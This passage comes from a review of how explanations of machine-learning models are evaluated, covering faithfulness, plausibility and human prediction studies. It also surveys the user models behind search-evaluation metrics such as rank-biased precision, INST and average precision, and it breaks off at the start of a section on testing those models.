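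Dembinsky and colleagues measured faithfulness with an ablation score, which fell in two settings where other measures improved. In one, the type of background matched the label 95% of the time. Training on the clothes alone made the model more accurate and more reliant on the clothes, but the ablation score fell for all six explanation methods. In the other, which used the coloured square, a combination of the training methods improved accuracy, reliance on the clothes and plausibility, but the ablation score fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues think training moved the explanation further towards the clothes than it moved the model. Before training, an explanation that highlighted the coloured square could be highly faithful and still look wrong to anyone who expected it to highlight a shirt.

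The fall in the ablation score is the least certain of these results, because training a model on images with parts missing may change how it reacts when a test removes parts of an image. The gap between plausibility and accuracy doesn't depend on that score, and the gap alone shows that a researcher can't infer a change in the model from an improvement in its explanations.

Faithfulness and plausibility need not conflict. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) compared explanation methods for text models and concluded that a method could do well on both, but it measured plausibility as agreement with explanations written by GPT-4 rather than by people. Jin and colleagues argue that the overlap score and the faithfulness score cannot indicate each other because they are independent once the explanation is fixed. That does not follow. Two thermometers in a room are independent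 once the temperature is fixed, yet each is a good guide to the other. The case against using plausibility as a stand-in for faithfulness has to rest on experiments like those of Dembinsky and colleagues.

### The case for plausibility

Some researchers defend plausibility as a requirement in its own right. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls it necessary for every purpose an explanation can have. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that plausibility matters because an explanation is useful only if people can understand it, and people make sense of things that fit their intuitions. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) makes a weaker claim, that plausibility is one factor that helps people understand and take in an explanation, separate from the other criteria the explanation has to meet.

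A doctor who sees a heat map over an empty corner of a scan may ignore it, even if it is faithful. But this preference for plausible explanations can also do harm. *Sensible AI* (2022) draws on a theory that people make sense of events by settling for a good-enough story instead of looking for the accurate one. In its example, a model relies on a spurious correlation, and the radiologist might not try to interpret the heat map accurately because a plausible reading is already available.

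Jin and colleagues reply that the defence confuses understanding an explanation with agreeing with it. Their example is a model that tells bees from flies. A vague heat map over the flower beside the bee is hard to interpret, but if a caption says that the model used the flower, the reader understands what went wrong. The explanation is still implausible, because readers know that a flower doesn't make an insect a bee. But it is more useful than a map highlighting the wings would be if the model had ignored them.

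They also prove a result about decisions that a person and a model make together. Suppose the bank's model is right about 80% of files and the reviewer, working alone, is right about 70%. The reviewer accepts the model's recommendation when the explanation is plausible and otherwise uses their own judgement. If explanations are equally plausible whether the model is right or wrong, the reviewer accepts the same share of good and bad recommendations. With a share of 60%, and with the reviewer equally accurate on every kind of file:

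accuracy together = 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 70% = 76%

Their combined accuracy is an average of the model's and the reviewer's, so it can never exceed the higher of the two. The bank would do better to use the model alone. Suppose instead that the explanations are more plausible when the model is right, so that the reviewer accepts 90% of good recommendations and 40% of bad ones. Together they are then right 86% of the time, better than either alone. This gain comes from the difference in plausibility between good and bad recommendations, so making every explanation more plausible doesn't produce it.

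The proof assumes that acceptance depends only on the explanation. A reviewer who knows which files they can't judge could defer to the model on those and be more accurate than either the reviewer or the model alone, even if the explanations were useless. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, participants who relied on their own knowledge distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But success of this kind comes from the reader's knowledge, so the explanation still deserves no credit.

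### Judges, gold standards and readers

An explanation metric can use people as judges, as a gold standard, or as readers. Judges say whether they approve of the explanation. People who provide the gold standard supply the marks or reasons that the explanation has to match. Readers use the explanation, and the metric records or predicts what they notice, what they come to believe and where they go wrong.

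Jacovi and Goldberg's argument rules out using people as judges or gold standards to test faithfulness, at least when those people have no independent evidence about the model. In both roles, a human opinion decides what counts as correct. When people serve as readers, their beliefs can be checked against the model's behavior. For example, if a loan reviewer reads some explanations and predicts what the model will do with a new file, the model's output determines whether the prediction was right, regardless of whether the reviewer liked the explanations.

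Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement of faithfulness, but they also describe fidelity, the degree to which an explanation leads to the same decisions as the model. For explanations that a computer can't run, they point to Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation, in which people predict the model's decision, without objecting to it.

These concerns still partly apply to readers. Even when readers predict decisions better than people who saw no explanation, the explanation may only have given the decision away. A written reason that ends "so the applicant can't afford the loan" lets anyone predict a rejection, even if the reason is invented. Testing readers on files without showing them the explanations avoids this particular problem.

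Faithfulness concerns why a model gives an answer, and a reader can predict the answer while being wrong about the reason. A reader who thinks that Zaman and Srivastava's model treats Rihanna as a researcher, when it treats her as a lawyer, would still correctly predict that it will say she is not a singer. Follow-up questions with different answers for a researcher and a lawyer could expose the mistake, but only if the experimenter thought to ask them. Good predictions from readers therefore can't replace a test of faithfulness.

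A test of faithfulness cannot replace readers either. Herrewijnen and colleagues leave simulatability out of their discussion because they believe it is rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. The loan reviewer's mistake suggests that simulatability involves something more. The bank's list was faithful, and every reason on it would have seemed sensible to a lender, but the reviewer misinterpreted the numbers.

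Faithfulness can also be measured separately from the reader model. The reader model might estimate only how likely someone is to notice each reason on a list, while ablation tests whether the reason is accurate. If convincing reasons attract more attention, an explanation then loses more points for a false but convincing reason than for a false reason that nobody reads.

A metric can still use readers' approval as a behaviour to predict. Fan and colleagues' trust ratings are good evidence of what people will believe, though useless as evidence about the answers. Jin and colleagues reject plausibility as a criterion but use it to predict approval. They treat overlap as a rough prediction of whether a user will find an explanation reasonable, and measure how well it correlates with the quality of the model's decisions. A method does well on this measure if its explanations look reasonable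 when the model is right and unreasonable when it is wrong. For 16 explanation methods on a task of grading brain tumours from scans, the correlations were only around 0.3 to 0.4, so a doctor who trusted the plausible explanations would often trust a wrong grade.

That measure tests usefulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights sensible words when it is right and punctuation when it is wrong. This system would pass the test without being faithful at all, so the measure would need a separate faithfulness test.

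The data used to build a reader model matter for the same reason. Schuff and colleagues could compare what their crowdworkers reported with the shading on each word, so a statistical model of the reports describes how people misread the shading. If the crowdworkers had instead rated how much they liked the shading, the model would describe their taste, and any metric built on it would measure approval.

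## Testing whether reader-free scores predict human understanding

Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted a formula as a substitute for testing with people, provided someone had first checked it against human results. To run that check, the bank could take six explanation methods, compute a comprehensiveness score for each, and split 210 trainee reviewers into seven groups. All the groups study the same past applications and the model's decisions on them. Six groups also see explanations, with a different method for each group, and the seventh sees none. Everyone then predicts the model's decisions on new applications. A method's gain is its group's accuracy minus the seventh group's. If comprehensiveness predicts understanding, methods with higher scores should produce larger gains.

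### Designing the test

An explanation can reveal the output that people are being asked to predict, as LIME does by displaying the model's predicted probability next to its list of important features. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this by explaining one set of inputs and testing people on another. They also ran a counterfactual version, in which people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the model's output for an edited version of the input. The explanation can stay in view because it covers only the original input.

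To keep people from scoring well through prior knowledge alone, Hase and Bansal made sure that the model was wrong in half of the test cases, so someone who always gave the correct answer would match the model only half the time. They also required a prediction for every case. If people can skip cases, a method that produces narrow rules can score well on just the few cases its rules cover.

Hase and Bansal tested the same people before and after showing them explanations. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) objected that people may improve in the second round through practice, so they put different people in each condition. They also added a second control group, which saw heat maps of whatever stands out in an image, computed without the model. This group should also do better if any heat map makes people study the images more carefully. Participants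 could look back at the training examples during the test, because some of Hase and Bansal's participants had found them hard to remember.

### Six heat-map methods on three tasks

Colin and colleagues gathered data from 1,150 people online. After they had removed careless participants, about 240 remained for each of three tasks, or 30 per condition. Participants studied five images with an image classifier's answers, predicted its answers for seven new images without explanations, and repeated this twice with fresh images. Each task had two classes and a different purpose:

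- Husky or wolf: the classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and participants had to discover this bias.
- Leaves: the classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape, and participants had to learn its strategy.
- Foxes: a standard classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to understand its mistakes.

These are the average percentages of correct predictions over the three rounds:

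| Heat map during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Computed without the model | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Saliency | 66 | 85 | 60 |
| Gradient × Input | 66 | 80 | 57 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71 | 83 | 59 |
| SmoothGrad | 74 | 85 | 56 |
| Occlusion | 75 | 83 | 55 |
| Grad-CAM | 82 | 83 | 54 |

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no explanation on the husky task, as were Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on the leaves task. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues summarize each result as a ratio, so Grad-CAM's usefulness on the husky task is 82 ÷ 62, or about 1.3. They also conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but on the leaves task, the group shown unrelated heat maps did slightly better than the group shown no heat maps.

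Faithfulness, measured with a score based on deletion curves, had a weak and possibly negative relation to usefulness. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were the least useful on the husky and leaf tasks.

The husky task provides the best evidence for this, because the methods differed by 17 points, a large enough difference for a good score to predict. On the leaves, five of the six methods were within 2.5 points of one another. Each group gave only 630 answers, so chance alone would typically produce gaps of about two points, and no score could predict the order well. That leaves one task with six methods, too few for even a correlation of 0.8 to quite reach statistical significance. The results are a good reason not to choose a method by its deletion score, but they are too limited to support Colin and colleagues' suggestion that pursuing faithfulness makes explanations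 less useful.

The deletion score also measures faithfulness imperfectly, and errors in a score weaken its correlation with other measures. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) points out that such scores depend on the replacement value, on how much of the image the researcher removes at a time, and on whether the researcher tracks the model's confidence in the class it predicted or in the correct one.

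Colin and colleagues looked for a better predictor of usefulness. They estimated the complexity of each method's heat maps from how well a standard image format could compress them. On the husky task, the simplest maps were the most useful, but complexity didn't explain the failure on foxes.

The similarity of the two classes was a better predictor of how much the heat maps helped. It was measured with a formula that approximates human judgement of how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes look. The more alike these regions were, the less the heat maps helped, and on the fox task they looked alike for every method. This makes sense because a heat map shows where the important evidence is but not what it is. If it highlights the ears of both foxes, participants still don't know whether pointed ears count in favour of a kit fox or a red fox. The correlation was strong, but part of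 it probably comes from other differences between the three tasks. The measure is also not reader-free, because it assumes something about what people can tell apart.

### Explanations that carry little information

When a score fails to predict people's gains, it may be missing something about readers. But it could also fail because none of the explanations carried much information, or because the task was so easy or so hard that no explanation could make a difference. Colin and colleagues can rule out these other causes for the husky task, where some methods raised accuracy a great deal and others hardly at all, but not for the fox task. To test whether the heat maps carried enough information, one could train a simple program, as a rough ideal reader, to predict the classifier's output from them. If the program succeeded where people failed, the heat maps did contain the information.

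Hase and Bansal's earlier results show that a score may have little to predict. They tested five explanation methods on movie reviews and income data, collecting 2,166 predictions from 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics. LIME raised accuracy by 11 points on the income data, and a method that compares each input with a similar training example raised it by almost 10 points in the counterfactual tests. Nothing else had a clear effect. They made ten comparisons by type of data and ten by type of test, and each set contained one significant result. We would expect one false positive in twenty by chance, so even these two gains are uncertain. The margins of error were also about 10 points either way, so the experiment could have missed other useful gains. They didn't compute any reader-free scores, but no score could have predicted differences this uncertain.

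Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, measured both faithfulness and people's predictions. They used LIME, SHAP and Anchor to explain the decisions of three detectors, which classify a text as written by a person or by a language model. LIME and SHAP (which is based on Shapley values) give each word a number. Anchor finds a rule, for instance that the detector will probably classify a text containing "delve" as machine-written.

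One of their faithfulness tests mixes sentences from human and machine texts in a single document. If the detector classifies the mixture as machine-written, the word the explanation ranks highest should come from a machine-written sentence. SHAP passed 69% of the time, Anchor 59%, random rankings 57% and LIME 55%. Their other test removes the top-ranked words and checks whether the detector's accuracy falls. On texts that the detectors classified correctly, removing ten words cut accuracy by 50% with SHAP's ranking and 47% with LIME's. But removing ten random words cut it by 51%, so the test couldn't be used to distinguish a good ranking from a useless one when ten words were removed.

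In the user study, 36 computer-science students predicted a detector's decisions, studied explanations of its decisions on other texts, and then predicted the original decisions again. Accuracy went from 76% to 78% with SHAP, from 69% to 70% with Anchor, and from 74% to 64% with LIME. Only the drop with LIME was significant, although the students rated LIME the most useful of the three.

Schoenegger and colleagues fairly conclude that good automatic scores did not mean the explanations were useful, since SHAP's gain was too small to distinguish from zero. But the test with mixed documents ranked the three methods in the same order as the students' results, with SHAP first and LIME last. Two rankings of three methods match by chance one time in six, so this is only weak evidence for the score. LIME also showed only ten words per text while SHAP marked every word, and this difference may have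 affected the students more than faithfulness did.

Explanations that language models write about their own answers may convey more. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested people and language-model judges before and after they saw such explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes those results as positive, and also found that these explanations help in predicting a model's behaviour. If written explanations do convey more, they would be better for testing whether faithfulness scores predict people's gains.

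### Tasks that people can do without the explanation

In another earlier study, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 members of the public and 11 experts saw an image and a classifier's answer, and judged whether the answer was right. People can often do this for everyday objects just by looking at the image.

One group saw heat maps from a program that marks the most noticeable object in an image without using the classifier. On everyday images, this group was right 72% of the time, compared with 73% for Grad-CAM and 74% for a second attribution method. These differences were not significant. The information about the classifier in the real heat maps made no measurable difference, so a faithfulness score could not have predicted who would do well.

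Nguyen and colleagues tested scores that measured how well each heat map matched a box that people had drawn around the object. The correlations between these scores and participants' accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. But only about two people on average judged each image with each method, and even an excellent predictor would correlate only moderately with the average of two yes-or-no answers.

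In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to the bank's. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts. Participants decided whether a loan applicant, a card payment or some other case was risky. They saw the model's score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values with short written reasons. The researchers used eight versions of the Shapley method, which differed in what they substituted for a missing feature.

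No version significantly changed how often participants were right. The version with the best deletion score and the version with the best insertion score were both among the three that participants tended to call confusing. In individual cases, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that higher faithfulness or sparsity scores were not associated with greater clarity or confidence. Three of the versions raised the odds of greater confidence by about half without significantly improving accuracy, which is a bad sign for human oversight.

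This is good evidence that deletion and insertion scores don't predict which explanations people find clear, but much weaker evidence about understanding. Participants could see the model's score, so they never had to predict it, and they were far less likely to be right when that score was wrong. They were probably following the model most of the time. If so, an explanation could have made them more accurate only by exposing the model's mistakes.

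### Scores that become targets

Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) also used people's ratings as the main outcome in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*. They studied systems that answer questions and pick out supporting sentences from Wikipedia. A public leaderboard ranks these systems by how well their answers and supporting sentences match an answer key. Seventy-five crowdworkers rated the output of ten real systems and five artificial ones, for instance on whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5.

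An earlier study that Schuff and colleagues cite suggests that unreliable ratings don't explain a result like this. In that study, two kinds of human rating correlated at 0.82 with each other, while the best of 11 automatic scores correlated at only 0.39 with the ratings.

The leaderboard's scores measure plausibility, so the experiment doesn't test faithfulness scores. But Schuff and colleagues give two reasons for caution that apply to any score. A single number mixes several qualities, so a developer who improves it can't tell which quality improved. And according to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being good once people make it their target. Schuff and colleagues compared systems submitted within 12 months of each other and found that the correlation between the leaderboard's main score and people's ratings fell over time, from moderately positive to negative in some cases. With only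 ten real systems, each period contained just a few, so the trend is suggestive at best.

The bank's developers could run into the same problem with comprehensiveness. Even if the score predicted reviewers' gains among today's methods, it might stop doing so once developers started building methods to maximize it. They would have to repeat the check against people.

*ConEx* (2026) makes a more optimistic case. It introduces a heat-map method that beat eight others on insertion and deletion with bird photographs and came first on all four measures in an evaluation of understandability. The paper presents this as evidence that faithfulness can make explanations easier to understand. But a method can lead on both faithfulness and understandability because its designers worked on both. To show that insertion and deletion scores predict understanding, the two evaluations would also have to rank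 the other methods similarly.

### Readers who cannot use a faithful explanation

An earlier set of experiments isolates the reader's effect better than any of these studies, although it didn't compute a faithfulness score. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to predict a model's price estimates for New York apartments. The model was a linear formula, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. Only some participants saw the formula. The model used two features for some participants and eight for others, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price.

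Anyone who saw the formula had a completely faithful explanation and could have worked out the price. An ideal reader would have made no errors, whether the formula had two features or eight. Real participants were most accurate with the two-feature formula and least accurate with the eight-feature one, doing worse than people who saw no formula. The researchers had predicted the first result but noticed the second only afterwards, in two of their four experiments.

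Missing information can't explain this, because the explanation contained everything participants needed. The task wasn't impossible either, since the two-feature group could do it. Both formulas would have received perfect faithfulness scores, so those scores would not have shown the difference.

Seeing the formula also made people worse at correcting the model when it badly overpriced unusual apartments, such as those with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers added a note pointing out what was unusual. This suggests that the formula had distracted participants from these details, which is a serious problem if their job is to catch a model's mistakes.

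A score can include an assumption about how readers behave, as search metrics do. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) studied a model that answers questions about images. They noticed that people expect a right answer when the heat map covers the part of the image that matters for the question. A set of heat maps should therefore help people predict the model's success if it covers that part more closely when the model is right than when it is wrong. A score based on this difference had a correlation above 0.9 with how well people predicted whether the model would be right.

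That number makes the score look better than it is. It comes from averages over groups of images, which hide the variation between individual images. People's accuracy also rose only from 57% without explanations to 60% with the best ones, so the score was predicting small improvements.

It is also easy to game. Ray and colleagues built fake heat maps that highlighted the centre of the image when a separate program predicted that the model would be right, and random regions when the program predicted it would be wrong. These maps scored almost twice as high as the team's best real explanations, although they showed nothing about how the model reached its answers.

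## How search metrics represent the user

People who build search engines have a similar problem. A list of results is useful only if somebody reads it, but developers can't recruit readers every time they adjust a ranking method. Many rely on offline evaluation, which reuses a fixed set of documents and queries. Assessors judge how relevant the documents are to each query. Any search engine can then run the queries, and a metric combines the judgements of the documents it returns into a score. According to Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues (2022), in *A Flexible Framework for Offline Effectiveness Metrics*, researchers have compared search engines this way for more than fifty years. They assume the score can stand in for users' satisfaction.

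Suppose someone wants to know how long a missed payment stays on a credit record. Two search engines return these lists, where 1 marks a relevant result and 0 an irrelevant one:

- List A: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0
- List B: 1, 0, 0, 0, 0

Neither list has anything relevant further down. List A contains more relevant results, but someone who reads only the first result finds none of them.

To score the lists, a researcher has to decide how much each position matters. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002) gave lower positions less weight because users are less likely to examine documents further down the list. They divided each document's relevance by the logarithm of its rank, so that with base 2 a document at rank 1,024 keeps a tenth of its value, and they suggested changing the base to model users with different habits. Many later metrics also weight each result's relevance by the attention a user is assumed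 to give it, but they model that attention in different ways.

### From reading on to a score

The C/W/L framework makes that attention explicit. It takes its name from three functions that Moffat, Thomas and Scholer, in *Users Versus Models*, used to describe a user. The user starts at the top of the list, reads the results in order and stops at some point. C(i) is the continuation probability, or the chance of reading on after result i. Everyone reads the first result, so the share of users who reach result i is

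V(i) = C(1) × C(2) × … × C(i − 1), with V(1) = 1

Adding up V over the whole list gives the average number of results that a user reads. Dividing by this total gives the attention weight, which is the share of all reading that goes to result i:

W(i) = V(i) ÷ (V(1) + V(2) + …)

The chance that result i is the last one a user reads is

L(i) = V(i) × (1 − C(i))

If r(i) is the relevance of result i, the score is

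score = W(1) × r(1) + W(2) × r(2) + …

Take 100 users, 20 of whom stop after each of the first five results. For list A:

| Rank | Relevance | C | V | W | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.2 |

The score is the share of the results users read that are relevant. These 100 users read 300 results between them. In list A, 80 of them read the relevant result at rank 2 and 40 read the one at rank 4, so the list scores 120 ÷ 300 = 0.40. In list B, all 100 read the relevant result at the top, so the list scores 100 ÷ 300 = 0.33.

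Any one of C, W and L determines the other two, so a researcher who picks weights for mathematical convenience also describes a user, even if unintentionally. That description can be checked because C(i) can be estimated from data. In *Data-Driven Evaluation Metrics for Heterogeneous Search Engine Result Pages*, Azzopardi, White and colleagues (2020) use search logs to estimate C(i) as the share of users whose last click was below result i, among all those whose last click was on result i or below.

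### The users behind common metrics

The standard metrics differ in what they imply about C, and they disagree about the two lists:

| Metric | Chance of reading on after result i | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at 5 | 1 up to rank 4, then 0 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| Discounted cumulative gain at 5 | log₂(i + 1) ÷ log₂(i + 2) up to rank 4, then 0 | 1.062 | 1.000 |
| Rank-biased precision, p = 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.313 | 0.300 |
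| Rank-biased precision, p = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.313 | 0.500 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 until a relevant result, then 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| INST, target of 1 | falls as the user nears the target | 0.273 | 0.608 |
| INST, target of 3 | falls as the user nears the target | 0.213 | 0.181 |

Precision at k is the share of the first k results that are relevant. It represents a user who reads exactly k results and gives each one equal attention.

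Järvelin and Kekäläinen introduced discounted cumulative gain (DCG). The table uses a common later version, which divides by log₂(i + 1) so that the discount begins at the second result. DCG is a total, not a rate, so it can exceed 1. Its user becomes more likely to continue further down the list, with a 63% chance of doing so after the first result and 96% after the tenth. Without a cut-off, this user would read infinitely many results on average, so researchers must stop the calculation at some rank.

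Alistair Moffat and Justin Zobel proposed rank-biased precision in *Rank-biased precision for measurement of retrieval effectiveness* (2008). Its user has the same chance p of going on after every result, and so reads 1 ÷ (1 − p) results on average. That is 3.3 results at p = 0.7 and 2 at p = 0.5. The weight on result i is (1 − p) × p^(i − 1), which gives:

- At p = 0.7, list A scores 0.3 × (0.7 + 0.343) = 0.313 and list B scores 0.3 × 1 = 0.300.
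- At p = 0.5, list A scores 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.125) = 0.313 and list B scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.500.

The relevance judgements are the same both times, so the user's assumed patience determines which list scores higher. The lists tie when p + p³ = 1, at a p of about 0.68. Two people comparing the same search engines, one at p = 0.65 and the other at p = 0.7, could therefore reach opposite conclusions even if they agree on how relevant every document is.

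In rank-biased precision, the user continues to the next result with a fixed probability, regardless of its rank or how useful the previous results were. Other metrics model adaptive users, whose behaviour depends on what they have found. The simplest is reciprocal rank, whose user reads until the first relevant result and then leaves, so the score is 1 divided by that result's rank. This suits somebody looking for a particular website, but the modelled user never gives up on a bad list.

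Moffat, Bailey and colleagues (2015), in *INST*, describe a user who wants a certain amount of relevant material, T, and becomes more likely to stop as they get closer to it. If T(i) is the amount still to find after result i, then

C(i) = ((i + T + T(i) − 1) ÷ (i + T + T(i)))²

If the user's target, T, is three relevant results, they have a 73% chance of continuing after an irrelevant first result and a 69% chance after a relevant one. They can stop before reaching the target or continue past it. On average, they read T + 0.25 results if every result is relevant and 2T + 0.5 if none is. A user who wants one or two relevant results does better with list B (for two, 0.281 against 0.255 for list A), while a user who wants three does better with list A.

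INST also requires more relevance judgements than rank-biased precision. In its user model, a small share of users read very far down the results, and unjudged documents make the score uncertain. With a target of 3, assessors might have to judge 105 results per query to keep that uncertainty below 0.05, whereas 19 are enough for rank-biased precision with the same average reading depth.

All of these metrics treat every result as equally long. Time-biased gain replaces rank with time, so a relevant result counts for less if the user has to read a long document before reaching it. Clarke (2013) explained in the talk *Time-Biased Gain* that using time can also account for summaries and near-duplicate documents. The score is in interpretable units, such as the number of relevant documents a user sees.

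### What users do and how they value it

Knowing how far people read doesn't settle what they get out of it. Someone who needs a single fact is satisfied by one good page, while someone compiling a list of sources benefits from each additional one. Carterette (2011), in *System Effectiveness, User Models, and User Utility*, separated these questions by splitting a metric into a model of browsing, a model of how useful each document is, and a model of how that usefulness adds up. The 2022 framework of Moffat and colleagues builds on this. It adds an aggregation function A(i), which is the value that users place on the list if they stop after result i:

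score = L(1) × A(1) + L(2) × A(2) + …

The extended framework is called C/W/L/A. Here are the two lists for users who always have a 70% chance of reading on, with four choices of A:

| What users value | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Total relevance of the results they read | 1.043 | 1.000 |
| Relevance of the last result they read | 0.313 | 0.300 |
| Average relevance of the results they read | 0.278 | 0.516 |
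| The best result they read | 0.700 | 1.000 |

The users behave identically in all four rows, but list A does better in the first two and list B in the others. List B does well on the average because 30% of users read only the first result, which is relevant in list B but not in list A.

Moffat and colleagues also define one user who gradually forgets earlier results, and another whose opinion blends the best result with the last one. Some established metrics need an aggregation function because C alone can't describe them. One is expected reciprocal rank, which treats a partly relevant result as having some chance of satisfying the user.

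For any list, the second row of the table is the same as the score for rank-biased precision at p = 0.7. Carterette had pointed out that rank-biased precision is also the expected relevance of the last result a user reads. The formula therefore fits both a user who cares about the rate of useful reading and a user who cares only about the last result they read. Because a score can fit more than one model of the user, researchers need evidence about how people value results, as well as how far they read, to know whether they have the right model.

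These aggregation functions also treat irrelevant results as having no value, but some do harm. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) tested six language models that answer questions from search results in their prompt. Each model received one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones. In one condition, the irrelevant passages were of a kind that rarely led the model to answer when it was given them alone. In the second, they were of a kind that usually did. Accuracy was 5 to 9 percentage points lower in the second condition than in the first, although any standard metric would give both sets of passages the same score.

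The position of the relevant passage also mattered, but the pattern differed from the one built into the metrics above. In a test on one of the models, accuracy was lowest when the passage was in the middle and recovered towards the end. Trappolini and colleagues propose a metric for this kind of reader that subtracts points for misleading passages. It predicts the accuracy of the models' answers better than the standard metrics do. The largest model they tested had 70 billion parameters, so newer models may be harder to mislead, but the results show that a user model made for one kind of reader can be wrong for another.

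### Metrics that seem to have no user

People often treat average precision as a measure of the search engine alone. To compute it, a researcher finds the precision at the rank of each relevant result and averages these values over all the relevant documents in the collection, counting zero for any that the engine missed. If the collection has two relevant documents, list A scores (1/2 + 2/4) ÷ 2 = 0.5 and list B scores (1/1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5.

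Moffat and Zobel objected that average precision depends on recall, the share of all relevant documents that a search finds, which real users can't judge. Moffat and colleagues use the C/W/L framework to illustrate the problem with a list that has relevant results at ranks 2, 5 and 6. To reproduce the list's average precision, the chance that a user continues after each of the six results has to be 1, 0.42, 1, 1, 0.46 and 0. This means that users never stop at an irrelevant result, and all who reach the last relevant one stop there. Users could follow these probabilities only if they knew about results they had not yet seen, and the 2022 framework paper calls such users "clairvoyant".

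Robertson (2008), in *A new interpretation of average precision*, had already described a more ordinary group of users who produce the same score. Each user stops after finding the number of relevant documents they want. Equal numbers of users want one, two, and so on, up to the number that exist. Average precision is the mean of their precision values when they stop. In list A, the users who want one document stop at rank 2 and those who want two stop at rank 4, so both groups have a precision of 1/2. In list B, the first group has a precision of 1, while the second never finds a second relevant document and counts as 0.

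The 2022 framework paper objects that some of Robertson's users still read to the last relevant document and know to stop there. This seems unfair to Robertson, because someone who wants two documents can stop at the second without knowing whether there is a third. The model does make a strange assumption about users as a group, which is that for every query the most demanding ones want exactly as many relevant documents as exist. Robertson suggests that topics with more written about them tend to be more complex and so require more reading. That could explain a loose connection but not an exact match, and Robertson calls the model naive.

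Robertson concludes more generally that "all measures based on relevance are user-oriented to some degree". A search engine's output is relevant only to somebody's request, and adding up relevance across ranks requires some view of how much each rank matters to that person. That person may be unrealistic, and the metric's designer may not have had them in mind. But a researcher who ranks search engines by average precision is choosing the engine that would suit Robertson's users, and should want to know whether real users resemble them.

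Diaz and Ferraro (2022), in *Offline Retrieval Evaluation Without Evaluation Metrics*, would prefer to assume as little about users as possible. They object that most metrics put so much weight on the top few results that they hardly register the interests of people who need many documents, such as lawyers searching for evidence. Their alternative is recall-paired preference, which compares two lists directly without scoring either. For each number i, it asks which list lets a user reach i relevant documents sooner, and counts one vote for that list. The result is the average of the votes:

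preference for A over B = (votes for A − votes for B) ÷ number of relevant documents

If two relevant documents exist, a user who wants one prefers list B and a user who wants both prefers list A, so the comparison is a tie.

This method is more sensitive than the usual metrics. On results from 110 search engines, it found a statistically significant difference between the two engines in 63% of pairs, compared with 53% for average precision and 23% for reciprocal rank. But some of those extra differences may be ones that few users would notice. Queries in that collection averaged about 70 relevant documents, and the method gives the position of the last one as much weight as that of the first. Diaz and Ferraro acknowledge that sensitivity alone doesn't show that a method is effective.

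The method still assumes that users want to reach their documents with as little reading as possible, and that every level of demand should count equally. Diaz and Ferraro also tried giving less demanding users more weight. With weights proportional to 1/i, list B would beat list A, so the result again depends on the assumed users.

*Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation* (2023) avoids these weights. It compares two lists by how well each serves its worst-off user, and breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off. List A would win, because someone who needs the document that list B missed is worse off than anyone who uses list A. This method replaces an assumption about how common each kind of user is with a judgement about whose needs come first.

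Many pairs of lists can be ordered without such a choice. If, counting from the top, one list has at least as many relevant results as the other at every rank, no reasonable metric that assumes people read downwards can give it the lower score. By this count, list B is ahead of list A at rank 1, level at ranks 2 and 3, and behind from rank 4 onwards, so which list is better depends on the user.

Moffat and Mackenzie (2023), in *How Much Freedom Does An Effectiveness Metric Really Have?*, used the same results from 110 search engines to compare every pair of engines on 249 queries. Which engine scored higher depended on the metric in 5% of comparisons of the first five results, 17% for the first ten and 49% for the first hundred. So if people read only a few results, the choice of user model will rarely reverse the order of two lists for a single query. It can still change which engine has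 the higher average over many queries, because it affects the size of the difference between their scores on each query.

Researchers often report several metrics side by side. Moffat and Mackenzie instead recommend choosing the one metric that best fits the search engine's users, then counting how many of the comparisons would come out the same way under any metric. Choosing that metric well requires good evidence about how those users search.

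## How search researchers test their user models

Search researchers test their metrics and user models against how well people complete search tasks, how they read a page of results, and how they rate it afterwards. A metric can pass one of these tests and fail another. Its user model might describe how people read but not what they value, or its score might track satisfaction even though nobody reads the way the model describes.

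### Whether people find more with a higher-scoring engine

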